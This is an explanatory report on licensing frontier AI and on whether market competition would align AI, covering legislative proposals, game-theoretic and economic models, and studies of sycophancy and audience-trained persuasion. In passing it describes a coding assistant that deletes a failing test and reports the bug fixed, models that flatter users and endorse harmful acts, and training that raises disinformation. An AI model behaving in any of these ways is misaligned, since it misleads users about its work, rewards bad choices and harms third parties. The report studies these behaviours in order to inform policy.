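# Licensing advanced AI: whether the law can limit who builds it, and whether markets would align it better

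## What an AI licence is and why people disagree about it

An AI licence is permission from the state to build or release an AI model. Doing so without a licence is illegal, and the state can refuse or revoke one. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks in roughly this way. Since 2023 some AI developers, researchers and legislators have proposed the same for the most advanced AI, usually arguing that a regulator can watch a few developers more closely than many. Opponents reply that some developers would evade the requirement, and that it would protect firms that already have licences and weaken the competition that pushes companies to make AI reliable.

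### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Most frontier models were developed from large language models, which begin by learning to predict text. The developer gathers an enormous collection of writing and computer code and has the model repeatedly guess the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of guesses, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make later guesses slightly better. Weights are numbers that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by making it more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

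Engineers measure the computation used to train a model, called its compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested that 10^26 FLOP was perhaps more than any training run had used up to then. They noted that the most advanced models of that time cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run. The expense of training limits how many organisations a regulator would have to watch, but because running a model is so much cheaper, anyone who obtains the finished weights can use a capability they could never have afforded to build.

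A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can then monitor use, change the model or switch it off. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and modify the open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Weights can also leak. Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Even a model that stays on its owner's servers can gain abilities after release, because people find better ways to prompt it, train it further on special data or connect it to tools such as search engines. A test at release may therefore understate what the model will later do.

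An AI product is aligned to the degree that it does what its users and the people it affects would want. Misalignment can hurt the buyer or somebody else. If a coding assistant reports a bug as fixed when it has only deleted the test that exposed the bug, it hurts the customer, who may buy elsewhere next time. But if an assistant writes a flawless fraudulent email at its user's request, the user is satisfied and a stranger is defrauded. Economists call this second kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price leaves it out. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about how much of the harm from AI falls on buyers and how much falls on others.

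### Registration, disclosure, audit and licence

People who want AI regulation may have quite different laws in mind. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines registration, disclosure, auditing and licensing. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what each makes illegal.

Registration makes it illegal to develop advanced AI without notifying the state. A developer gives its name, and perhaps the size of its training run, and can then continue its work. The regulator learns which developers to watch but gains no control over what they do.

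Disclosure laws make it illegal to withhold or misstate certain facts. The usual model is American securities law. After the crash of 1929, Congress required companies to report material risks to investors, and the AI Disclosures Project (2025) argues that auditors, banks and journalists have used those reports to keep most firms honest. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. They require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe harms they look for and their measures against them. A pure disclosure law would allow a company to release a risky model as long as it described the risks honestly.

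Audit laws require somebody outside the company to test its models or check its claims. CSIS found in its survey of the law up to June 2026 that Illinois S.B. 315 requires frontier developers to use outside evaluators, whereas the California and New York laws require developers only to disclose whether they did.

A licence requirement makes the activity itself illegal until the state approves it. The developer must wait for that approval, whereas the other rules let it proceed while the regulator decides. A slow or underfunded regulator can therefore have the same effect as a refusal. From 2013 to 2017 Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which administers more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that a licence is above all "an act of exclusion", though it also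 imposes duties on whoever holds it.

Real laws mix these instruments, and a licence usually requires its holder to report and submit to inspection. Some powers are borderline cases. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a power is closer to a licence if developers have to wait for clearance.

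Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that licensing would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards, all of which would take months or years to establish. It added that many of its concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and audit.

### What the licence covers

A proposal to "license AI" could mean licensing a training run, the release of a model, or a firm.

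Under a licence to train, a developer needs consent before the training run begins. No model exists yet, so the regulator can judge only the plan, the organisation and its security. Anderljung and colleagues suggested conditions such as protecting the weights against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents and assessing risk before each new run. They gave several reasons for starting this early. A model can be stolen before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between building and deploying. And a firm may not intend to release a model at all, but to use it to develop other products to sell. They cited experimental aircraft as a precedent, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them.

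A licence to release, or approval before release, comes later and concerns one finished model. Medicines are licensed this way. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell call the general form approval regulation, in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and grants the licence partly or wholly on their results. The regulator can test the finished model, but approval before release does nothing about a model that someone steals from the laboratory or that its maker uses only in-house. A training licence is stronger on this point.

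A licence for a firm resembles a banking licence. The regulator approves an organisation, supervises it continuously and can withdraw its right to operate. The regulator does not need to make a separate decision for each model, but every dispute has higher stakes because it could ultimately shut the firm down.

A law that reserves frontier development for a few organisations must either license the firms themselves or make training licences so demanding that only a few can obtain them. Requiring approval before release does not in principle limit the number of developers, though the cost of approval may reduce it in practice. An objection to one design therefore may not apply to another.

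### The proposal of 2023

The modern proposal reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asks each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke the rules. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

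Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for requiring a licence should be. Altman said that a threshold based on compute would be easiest, but one based on capability would be more accurate, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had future systems in mind and did not think the models available then needed a licensing agency. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and that rules should not slow down startups or open-source work. When Senator Cory Booker raised corporate concentration, Altman saw both benefits and dangers. He thought a small number of leading developers would be easier to watch, but there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice.

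Lindsey Graham compared the idea to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favoured a safety review like the one for new drugs but warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Some critics later accused Altman of seeking such capture. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI and said only some tools might need a licence.

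In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest early statement of the idea. The 24 listed authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim. They started from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread fast through publication, imitation or theft. In response they proposed three "building blocks": a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Options for the third ranged from voluntary certification, to an authority with the power to fine, to a licence for deployment and possibly for development.

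The authors were more cautious about licensing than the paper's reputation suggests. They thought a licence was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They feared licensing could overburden developers if applied to the systems of 2023. They also conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, the firms already established in a market, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

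Several senators took up the idea that year, including Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, whose framework combined licensing, registration, audits and disclosure. But by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while lighter ones based on disclosure became law. A federal order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. Altman's reversal doesn't show whether licensing is a good idea, because the argument for it doesn't depend on who makes it.

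### The case for a licence and the case against

Supporters want licences because some of the harms AI could cause can't be undone. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a fine after the event comes too late, and once the model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. Nuclear reactors already need approval before they are built. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a licence need apply only to those few, and officials can get to know each of them well. Smaller developers, researchers and ordinary users would carry on as before. Supporters consider some loss of competition among frontier developers a reasonable trade-off for knowing who is building the most dangerous systems and being able to stop them.

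Opponents argue that licensing would restrict the wrong people. The AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance but startups often cannot. It also doubts that officials could certify a model as safe when even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict how they will fail, and it argues that a certificate would therefore give false comfort. Anyone willing to ignore the law could also keep using open-weight models. Opponents who trust markets add that unreliable AI loses customers, and that a firm protected from competition has less reason to fear losing them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues more generally that regulation should correct a demonstrated market failure, with a tool that fits the failure, and only where the benefits exceed the costs.

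### Three questions in one dispute

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions: whether the law can restrict frontier development to licensed organisations, whether that restriction would make AI safer if it worked, and whether markets would align AI without it.

Whether the law can confine AI development to licence holders is a practical question that depends on chips, detection, copying and developers abroad. In 2023 Altman thought international standards could work because so few companies make competitive AI chips and the United States has power over them. In a Brookings essay, Wheeler drew the opposite conclusion from pirate radio. His commission had once shut down a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter, and he expected open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. They were partly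 describing different things, since a laptop can run or adapt a small model but cannot train a frontier one.

Someone may think the law can confine advanced AI to a few firms and still think that doing so would be harmful. They might argue that frontier training takes so much hardware that the law could probably shut out most newcomers, but that the public would then depend on a handful of firms, with fewer rivals and outside researchers to expose their mistakes. Marcus came near this position at the hearing. He wanted review before release, but he was also scared of a small number of companies shaping people's beliefs.

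Other critics answer no to both, as Kapoor and Narayanan did in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). There is a tension between saying that a licence cannot be enforced and saying that it would stifle competition, because a licence that everyone can evade stifles nobody. The two complaints can both hold if they concern different people, as when a law-abiding startup gives up while an anonymous downloader or a foreign laboratory carries on. Critics who make both complaints should therefore say who would obey and who would not, and supporters should address the same two groups.

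A person can doubt the market and still oppose licensing. Wheeler rejected the licence as impractical and anti-competitive, but in the same essay asked for a new federal agency with enforceable standards for all AI providers, large and small. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea", and the licence was the third he rejected. A person can also trust the market to prevent some harms and not others. They may expect competition to drive out a coding assistant that deletes tests, because its buyers suffer, but expect much less of it when the victim is neither buyer nor seller. They could still prefer disclosure or audit to a licence, depending on how bad the remaining harms are and whether anyone could repair them afterwards.

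## Why competition might produce aligned AI

Some opponents of licensing trust markets to align AI, because unreliable products lose customers. In the strongest version of their argument, competition also leads companies to fund alignment research, including research on faults nobody yet knows how to fix. If so, a licensing requirement that kept competitors out would slow that research.

### Ordinary training and ordinary incentives

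Some people who expect alignment without special government effort think ordinary training is enough. In their view, developers who collect examples and ratings of good behaviour, and train on them as well as they can, will end up with an aligned model. Others expect such training to leave faults but think commercial incentives will lead companies to fix them, because those that do will sell more.

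If ordinary training is enough to align AI, a monopolist would align its models about as well as a competitive firm would, and closing the market might raise prices without making AI any less aligned. If alignment depends on commercial incentives, closing the market removes them. Someone who opposes licences on the ground that competition aligns AI therefore needs to show that alignment depends on those incentives. The good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence for this, because companies used ordinary training methods while also competing with each other.

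Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that customers and the law will shape the values of AI systems more than their developers' values will. Companies that don't give customers what they want generally lose to competitors that do, and he thinks this already happens with commercial products such as GPT-4. He doubts there will be a single "first" general AI whose makers could impose their values on the world. Instead, he expects a long series of products, each somewhat more capable than the last. He concludes that policymakers should worry less about the character of AI executives and more about markets and institutions.

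Barnett concedes that the economics of training concentrate development in a few firms, which makes them harder to displace, and that a government might monopolise the field. He also assumes that someone solves the technical problem of giving a model the values its developers intend, so his claim is about whose wishes an AI will then follow.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that the inability to align a very powerful model could become the main obstacle to deploying it, so even a developer who cared only about winning the race should invest in alignment. He expected the alignment methods of the time, which relied on people judging a model's behaviour, to fail once models did things people could not check, such as writing 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. He doubted that a company could deploy such a model across the economy unless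 it could show that the model would obey the law.

Much of the pressure Aschenbrenner had in mind is political. He expected governments, journalists and the developers' own employees to block an unsafe release, so his argument gives little support to the view that markets need no help from the state. His argument also depends on people noticing the problem. A company has to fix faults that would lose it sales, but a fault that stays hidden until after release doesn't affect sales at the time, and a developer that has fixed every visible fault may wrongly conclude that none remain. The pressure he describes also applies only to deployment, and a developer can use an unreleased model internally. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as one reason for licensing training as well as release.

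### How misaligned rivals could serve a user well

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) formalized the market argument mathematically. They found conditions under which a user could do as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system.

The model has one user, Alice, and several AI providers. Alice must choose an action, such as a treatment, and the best choice depends on something she doesn't know, such as which disease the patient has. The providers' systems have information about it, but each provider also has its own preferences about what Alice does. Each provider first commits to how its system will answer, much as a company does when it releases an AI model with fixed weights. Alice then learns how each system behaves, questions them, and chooses the best action she can based on their answers. The question is how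 well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing its own system while the others keep theirs.

Utility is a number from 0 to 1 for how much someone values an outcome. The central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus or minus a constant, is close to Alice's utility. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. ε (epsilon) is the largest gap between this adjusted average and Alice's utility across all possible actions and states of the world. No single provider has to be close to Alice, as long as the providers' differences from her offset one another. Adding a provider with new preferences can make the condition easier to meet but never harder.

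Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults models from rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. Suppose there are two drugs and two equally common types of patient, whom the doctor can't tell apart without help. Each company values a prescription at the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug or minus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the rival's.

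| Patient and prescription | Doctor's utility | Maker of drug A | Maker of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, drug A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Type 1, drug B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Type 2, drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Type 2, drug B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In every row the doctor's utility is the simple average of the two makers' utilities, so ε is 0. Suppose the doctor uses only the model from the maker of A, which recommends A for everyone. The doctor's average utility is 0.70, the maker of A gets 0.90 and the maker of B gets 0.50. The maker of B can do better by releasing an honest model that recommends whichever drug suits the patient. The doctor switches because honest advice raises the doctor's average utility to 0.75, and the maker of B also gets 0.75. If the maker of B recommended its own drug slightly too often, the maker of A could win the doctor back with more accurate advice. Neither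 company can gain from further changes once the doctor has the best advice available.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the system that is best for Alice, so no weighted average of the providers' utilities would rise either. One such average matches Alice's utility to within ε. Her utility in equilibrium is therefore at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would give her, because the average can be off by ε both in equilibrium and after the switch.

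Collina and colleagues proved versions of this guarantee for three ways of using AI. In the first, Alice consults every provider before each decision, and the 2ε bound holds if a perfectly aligned system could have led her to the best action given everything she and the providers know. In the second, Alice is not perfectly rational. She reports her honest estimates during the conversation and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always do so. She still comes close to the best possible result if her information and the providers' largely overlap, though she loses a little more through mistakes and imperfect estimates. In the third, Alice tests all the providers and then signs up with the best one, as a company might after a trial period, and the 2ε bound holds without any assumption about how information is distributed.

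Having several models to consult isn't enough if their makers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom acts as if the other did not exist. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no further information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to win as many acquittals as possible. The judge combines what they say and gets an average utility of 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. The condition holds, because the judge's utility is exactly the sum of the lawyers' utilities. The shortfall arises because neither lawyer responds to the other.

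The providers in this theory gain or lose from Alice's actions, whether or not she picks them, and don't seek subscription fees. The theory therefore describes competition to influence decisions, which is only part of what AI companies compete for.

### Biases that every provider shares

Averaging cancels biases only when they point in different directions. Suppose some patients benefit more from rest (0.7) than from either drug (0.6). Suppose also, ignoring the makers' rivalry, that each maker values any prescription at 0.2 more than its effect on the patient, because a habit of prescribing enlarges the market for them all. Every maker then values a drug at 0.8 and rest at 0.7. Any weighted average of their values is the same, so it wrongly ranks a drug above rest. No maker gains by telling the doctor about rest, so adding more companies with the same bias does not change this ranking.

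More generally, if every provider overvalues one option relative to another by at least some amount, so does every weighted average of the providers. AI developers could easily share such a bias, because they might train on similar text, learn from similar human ratings or all profit when people spend longer with their products.

Collina and colleagues consider a more hopeful case in which every developer aims at the user's true preferences but misses at random. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough systems will probably satisfy the condition. By their formula, 415 independently developed systems are enough to ensure a 95 percent chance of success with ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world and an ε of 0.1. This figure is cautious, and far fewer systems can be enough if their weights are well chosen. But only a few companies can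 afford to train a frontier model, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. A licence that further reduced the number of companies would make the condition harder to meet, especially if it removed the developers least like the rest.

### What the experiments measured

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable weighted averages exist in practice. For moral judgements, they had the language model GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 scenarios under one prompt and treated those scores as the human's preferences. They used 100 rewordings of the prompt to represent imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single system. For films, they used real average ratings as the human preferences, and the best combination's error was about 75 percent lower than the best single system's, or 71 percent lower when the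 weights had to sum to one. An unweighted average did worse on the films than the best single system. The best combinations gave weight to an average of about 18 of the 100 systems for moral judgements and 26 for films.

They also compared nine language models with individual respondents to American opinion surveys. A weighted combination of the models again matched people better than any single model did. In further simulations, providers competed to advise a user, and each repeatedly adjusted its advice in response to the others. The maximum number of providers ranged from two to six, depending on the simulation. The user never did worse than the theory predicted, and in most cases adding a second provider brought a significant gain.

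These results support the condition more than the conclusion about real markets. The experimenters gave the simulated companies simple preferences, and in the test of moral judgements one language model played both the human and all 100 systems. The survey data are more realistic because different models gave the answers and real people supplied the preferences, but even there nobody observed companies changing their products to win customers.

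### Many users with different wishes

A model with a single user, Alice, can't represent a population that disagrees. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that the result depends on whether a provider can treat them differently. If it can, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can, providers compete separately for each user. Under a fairly mild condition, every user then does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned system that has only the information common to all providers.

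If each provider must offer everyone the same system, the same condition no longer guarantees anything. The researchers constructed a case in which users learn almost nothing useful from the systems, because a provider withholds information from everybody to prevent some users from acting in ways it dislikes. A stronger condition restores good results under further assumptions, but it fitted the survey data less well, with errors about 40 percent larger. The researchers treat open-weight models as systems that are the same for everyone, so their theory doesn't suggest that publishing weights helps every user. However, the theory leaves out users' ability to retrain an open-weight model to suit themselves.

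### When safety lowers a firm's costs

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one upstream AI developer sells access to its model to several downstream firms that compete for profit. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves labour but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

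An agency's cost per unit of output is c = a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The agency's loss from imperfect training is measured by b, and β (beta) is how quickly more data reduces that loss. More safety data keeps lowering the cost, but by less and less. If a is 0.35, b is 0.15 and β is 0.5, the cost is 0.50 with one unit of data, 0.40 with nine units and 0.375 with 36.

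Suppose two agencies sell partly interchangeable services, with a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They pay no access fee, and each has a unit cost of 0.5. In the standard model of competition that Tsoy uses, each chooses how much to sell and prices adjust to demand. The first agency sells (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)), where γ (gamma) is the substitutability and c₁ and c₂ are the two costs. Its profit per unit of market size is the square of that quantity. With both costs at 0.5 the quantity is 0.75/3.75, or 0.2, and the profit is 0.040. If safety training cuts costs to 0.4, the profits before paying for the training are:

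| Who cuts costs | First agency | Second agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Only the first | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.115 |

When only the first agency invests, it gains about 0.024, but the industry as a whole gains only 0.019 because some of the agency's gain is business taken from its rival. If the training costs each agency 0.020, investing raises an agency's profit whatever the other does, from 0.040 to 0.044 if the other doesn't invest and from 0.035 to 0.038 if it does. So both invest, and each ends up with 0.038, less than the 0.040 it started with. If they had colluded to maximise their joint profit, neither would have paid for the training. This is why Tsoy finds that competing downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

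Competing firms may still invest too little for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would maximise industry profit plus the benefit to consumers, without counting direct harm from accidents. Competing firms exceed that level only when there are enough of them and their products are similar enough. In this model, two firms never reach it, and at a substitutability of 0.5 at least eight are needed to exceed it. Adding firms can also reduce how much each invests in its own safety training, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting its unit cost.

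The upstream provider's safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider earns only what it can negotiate in access fees. If it captures half of the gain, it will turn down training that costs $60 million and is worth $100 million to its customers, because it would get back only $50 million. The customers would be better off sharing the cost, but they each bargain separately. The provider may therefore invest too little even to maximize the industry's own profit.

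A licence for frontier development would limit the number of upstream providers, but in this model it is competition among downstream firms that raises safety. Tsoy briefly sketches a version with several providers, in which customers pay lower fees but safety investment stays the same. If that sketch is right, a licence could make AI more expensive without making it less safe, provided that downstream firms still compete. The sketch leaves out innovation by new developers, so it isn't conclusive. Still, a finding that competition among AI users raises safety doesn't show that competition among AI developers would do the same.

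### When buyers cannot judge what they buy

Collina and colleagues assume that Alice knows how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers. They acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption, and that companies may not find the equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler settings.

Buyers are most like Alice when they can easily check results. A software company can run the code an assistant writes, and the seller may lose a contract if a trial reveals a fault. A doctor, however, may wait months to see whether a treatment worked and never learn whether another would have worked better. If buyers can't recognise better alignment, a developer that spends more on it can't charge more for it, and a cheaper product that looks the same wins. Users may also prefer flattery to accuracy, in which case competition rewards flattery. The assumption is therefore more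 plausible for a large firm with its own testing staff than for an individual asking for medical advice.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The first theory of Collina and colleagues covers only the user's interests and leaves out externalities. If competition worked perfectly, a fraudster would get an assistant that is excellent at helping with fraud. By the theory's standard this would be a success, because the victim's loss is not included.

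Suppose a safeguard against fraud costs $2 a month for each customer and saves strangers $10. Society gains $8, but a developer that includes the safeguard must charge more or accept a lower profit. Its customers get nothing extra for the money, and the model may refuse a few customers' legitimate requests. A rival without the safeguard can undercut it. Customers may be victims of fraud too, and may all prefer a world with safeguards, but one person's choice of assistant has almost no effect on their own risk.

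People harmed by a business can sometimes negotiate with it. For example, a café whose music disturbs two neighbours can agree to turn it down or compensate them. Victims of AI-assisted fraud can't bargain with the developer beforehand because they are numerous, scattered and unknown until the fraud happens. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) lists deceptive product claims and disinformation among the harms that typically fall on the public, while the organisations that deploy the AI may be held responsible only if the law makes them liable.

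A firm takes account only of the part of b that it pays itself, through lost customers, fines or damages. Under Tsoy's cost formula, if β is 0.5, a firm that pays a quarter of the cost of accidents chooses roughly 40 percent as much safety training as it would if it paid the whole cost. Higher fines or wider liability would increase the amount the firm pays and so its investment in safety, but would also make using AI less profitable. An externality is therefore a reason for some rule, but not necessarily for a licence. A licence is easier to justify when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

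### Failures too large or too rare to learn from

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors that become less common as training data grow, and excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency, for example, sees many small mistakes and can compare their estimated cost with the price of more training. Its customers also see the mistakes and can leave. Companies and customers can't respond in these ways to a failure that has never happened and might happen only once.

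A developer also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million on removing the risk, even though removing it is worth $10 billion to society. Liability law can't close this gap, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have, but compulsory insurance might close part of it.

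The people who run a company also have reasons of conscience, fear and politics to be cautious, but competition does little to strengthen these. Company leaders would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else, and Aschenbrenner may be right that the public would not accept a visible risk of that size. Customers can punish a developer only after something has gone wrong, and some of the harms that supporters of licensing worry about would be irreversible. The market argument is therefore weakest for the risks that a licence is supposed to address.

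### Whether safety demands fall harder on incumbents

The AEI objected to licensing because large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than startups. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an effect that favors new entrants instead. The public and regulators watch large companies more closely, so an incumbent has to make its model safer to protect its reputation. If safety makes a model less useful to customers, an entrant can compete by offering a less safe one.

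In a simple statistical model of this, each company trains on a set of examples and decides how many to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. The incumbent has to meet a stricter safety limit than the entrant, and customers choose whichever company's model performs better. If the entrant has no safety limit, it can match the incumbent's performance with a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has unlimited data. Past a certain point, more data doesn't help the incumbent, because some of its examples always pull its model away from the most useful answer.

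With finite data, the entrant's advantage appears only once the incumbent's dataset is large enough. Before that, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. In a middle range, the amount it needs grows as the incumbent's data to the power 0.75, an exponent based on figures from real language models, so if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the entrant needs only about eight times as much. Beyond that range, the amount the entrant needs stops growing, however much data the incumbent adds.

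The result depends on whether safety conflicts with usefulness. Tsoy assumes that safety training, done properly, leaves a model no less useful, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the two partly conflict. Each assumption suits some cases. A coding assistant that stops deleting tests is both safer and more useful to its buyer, so an entrant gains nothing by neglecting the problem. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon is less useful to the person who asked, so an entrant can win customers by refusing less often. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that such entry leads to a race to the bottom on safety.

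The AEI may still be right about paperwork, testing fees and lawyers, which cost a small firm more in proportion to its size. Jagadeesan and colleagues study limits on the product itself. They also find that entry becomes much harder as the entrant's safety limit approaches the incumbent's. With the same figures for language models, the entrant needs roughly 8 to 15 times as much data if the performance advantage it gets from its laxer limit is halved. A licence that held every frontier developer to one safety standard would remove that advantage. Exempting smaller developers would preserve it, but they would then compete partly by offering less safety.

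## What evidence shows about market pressure on AI behaviour

If competition aligned AI, products that misled their users or harmed other people would tend to lose customers. Nobody has run the ideal test, which would compare AI companies that face many rivals with similar companies that face few. Researchers have instead measured which AI behaviour people prefer and simulated what happens when a company trains for it. Companies have also changed or withdrawn products in a few real cases, and in each one it matters whether customers, courts or government caused this.

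### Flattery and the people who like it

A sycophantic model agrees with its users or flatters them more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 11,587 descriptions of personal situations and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percent more often. On Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Overall, the models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate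 on the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

Some of these figures are weaker than they look. The Reddit set contained only posters at fault, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half of them. For the other two sets, the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. The models are also old by now. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, dates the tests to between March and August 2025.

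The researchers then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, that bear more directly on the market argument. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the poster in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of the user's actions.

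Participants who got the flattering replies felt 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were 13 percent more inclined to use the flattering model again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest".

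This is a problem for the market argument, because the customer gets worse advice and still returns for more. Part of the harm also falls on a friend or relative who isn't the customer and never gets an apology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require audits of such behaviour before release.

The experiments probably overstate how many customers a company would lose by making its model honest. Each participant dealt with only one kind of model, paid nothing and reported an intention after a single conversation. Somebody who followed bad advice for a year might learn to distrust it. The critical version in the live chats was also harsh, as it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A warmer tone made little difference in the experiment that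 varied it. However, none of the experiments included a reply that took a middle position, which is a kind of honesty a company could sell.

### Training a model on what an audience chooses

Training AI models on customers' choices may lead to worse behaviour than flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tested this on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, based on real examples. For each example, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them and explained their choices.

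The researchers used two training methods. In the simpler one, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience would think of the messages. They never rewarded lying, and their prompts told the models to stay truthful. Afterwards GPT-4o checked a fresh set of messages for misrepresentation and disinformation. The results for text feedback were:

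| Market and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

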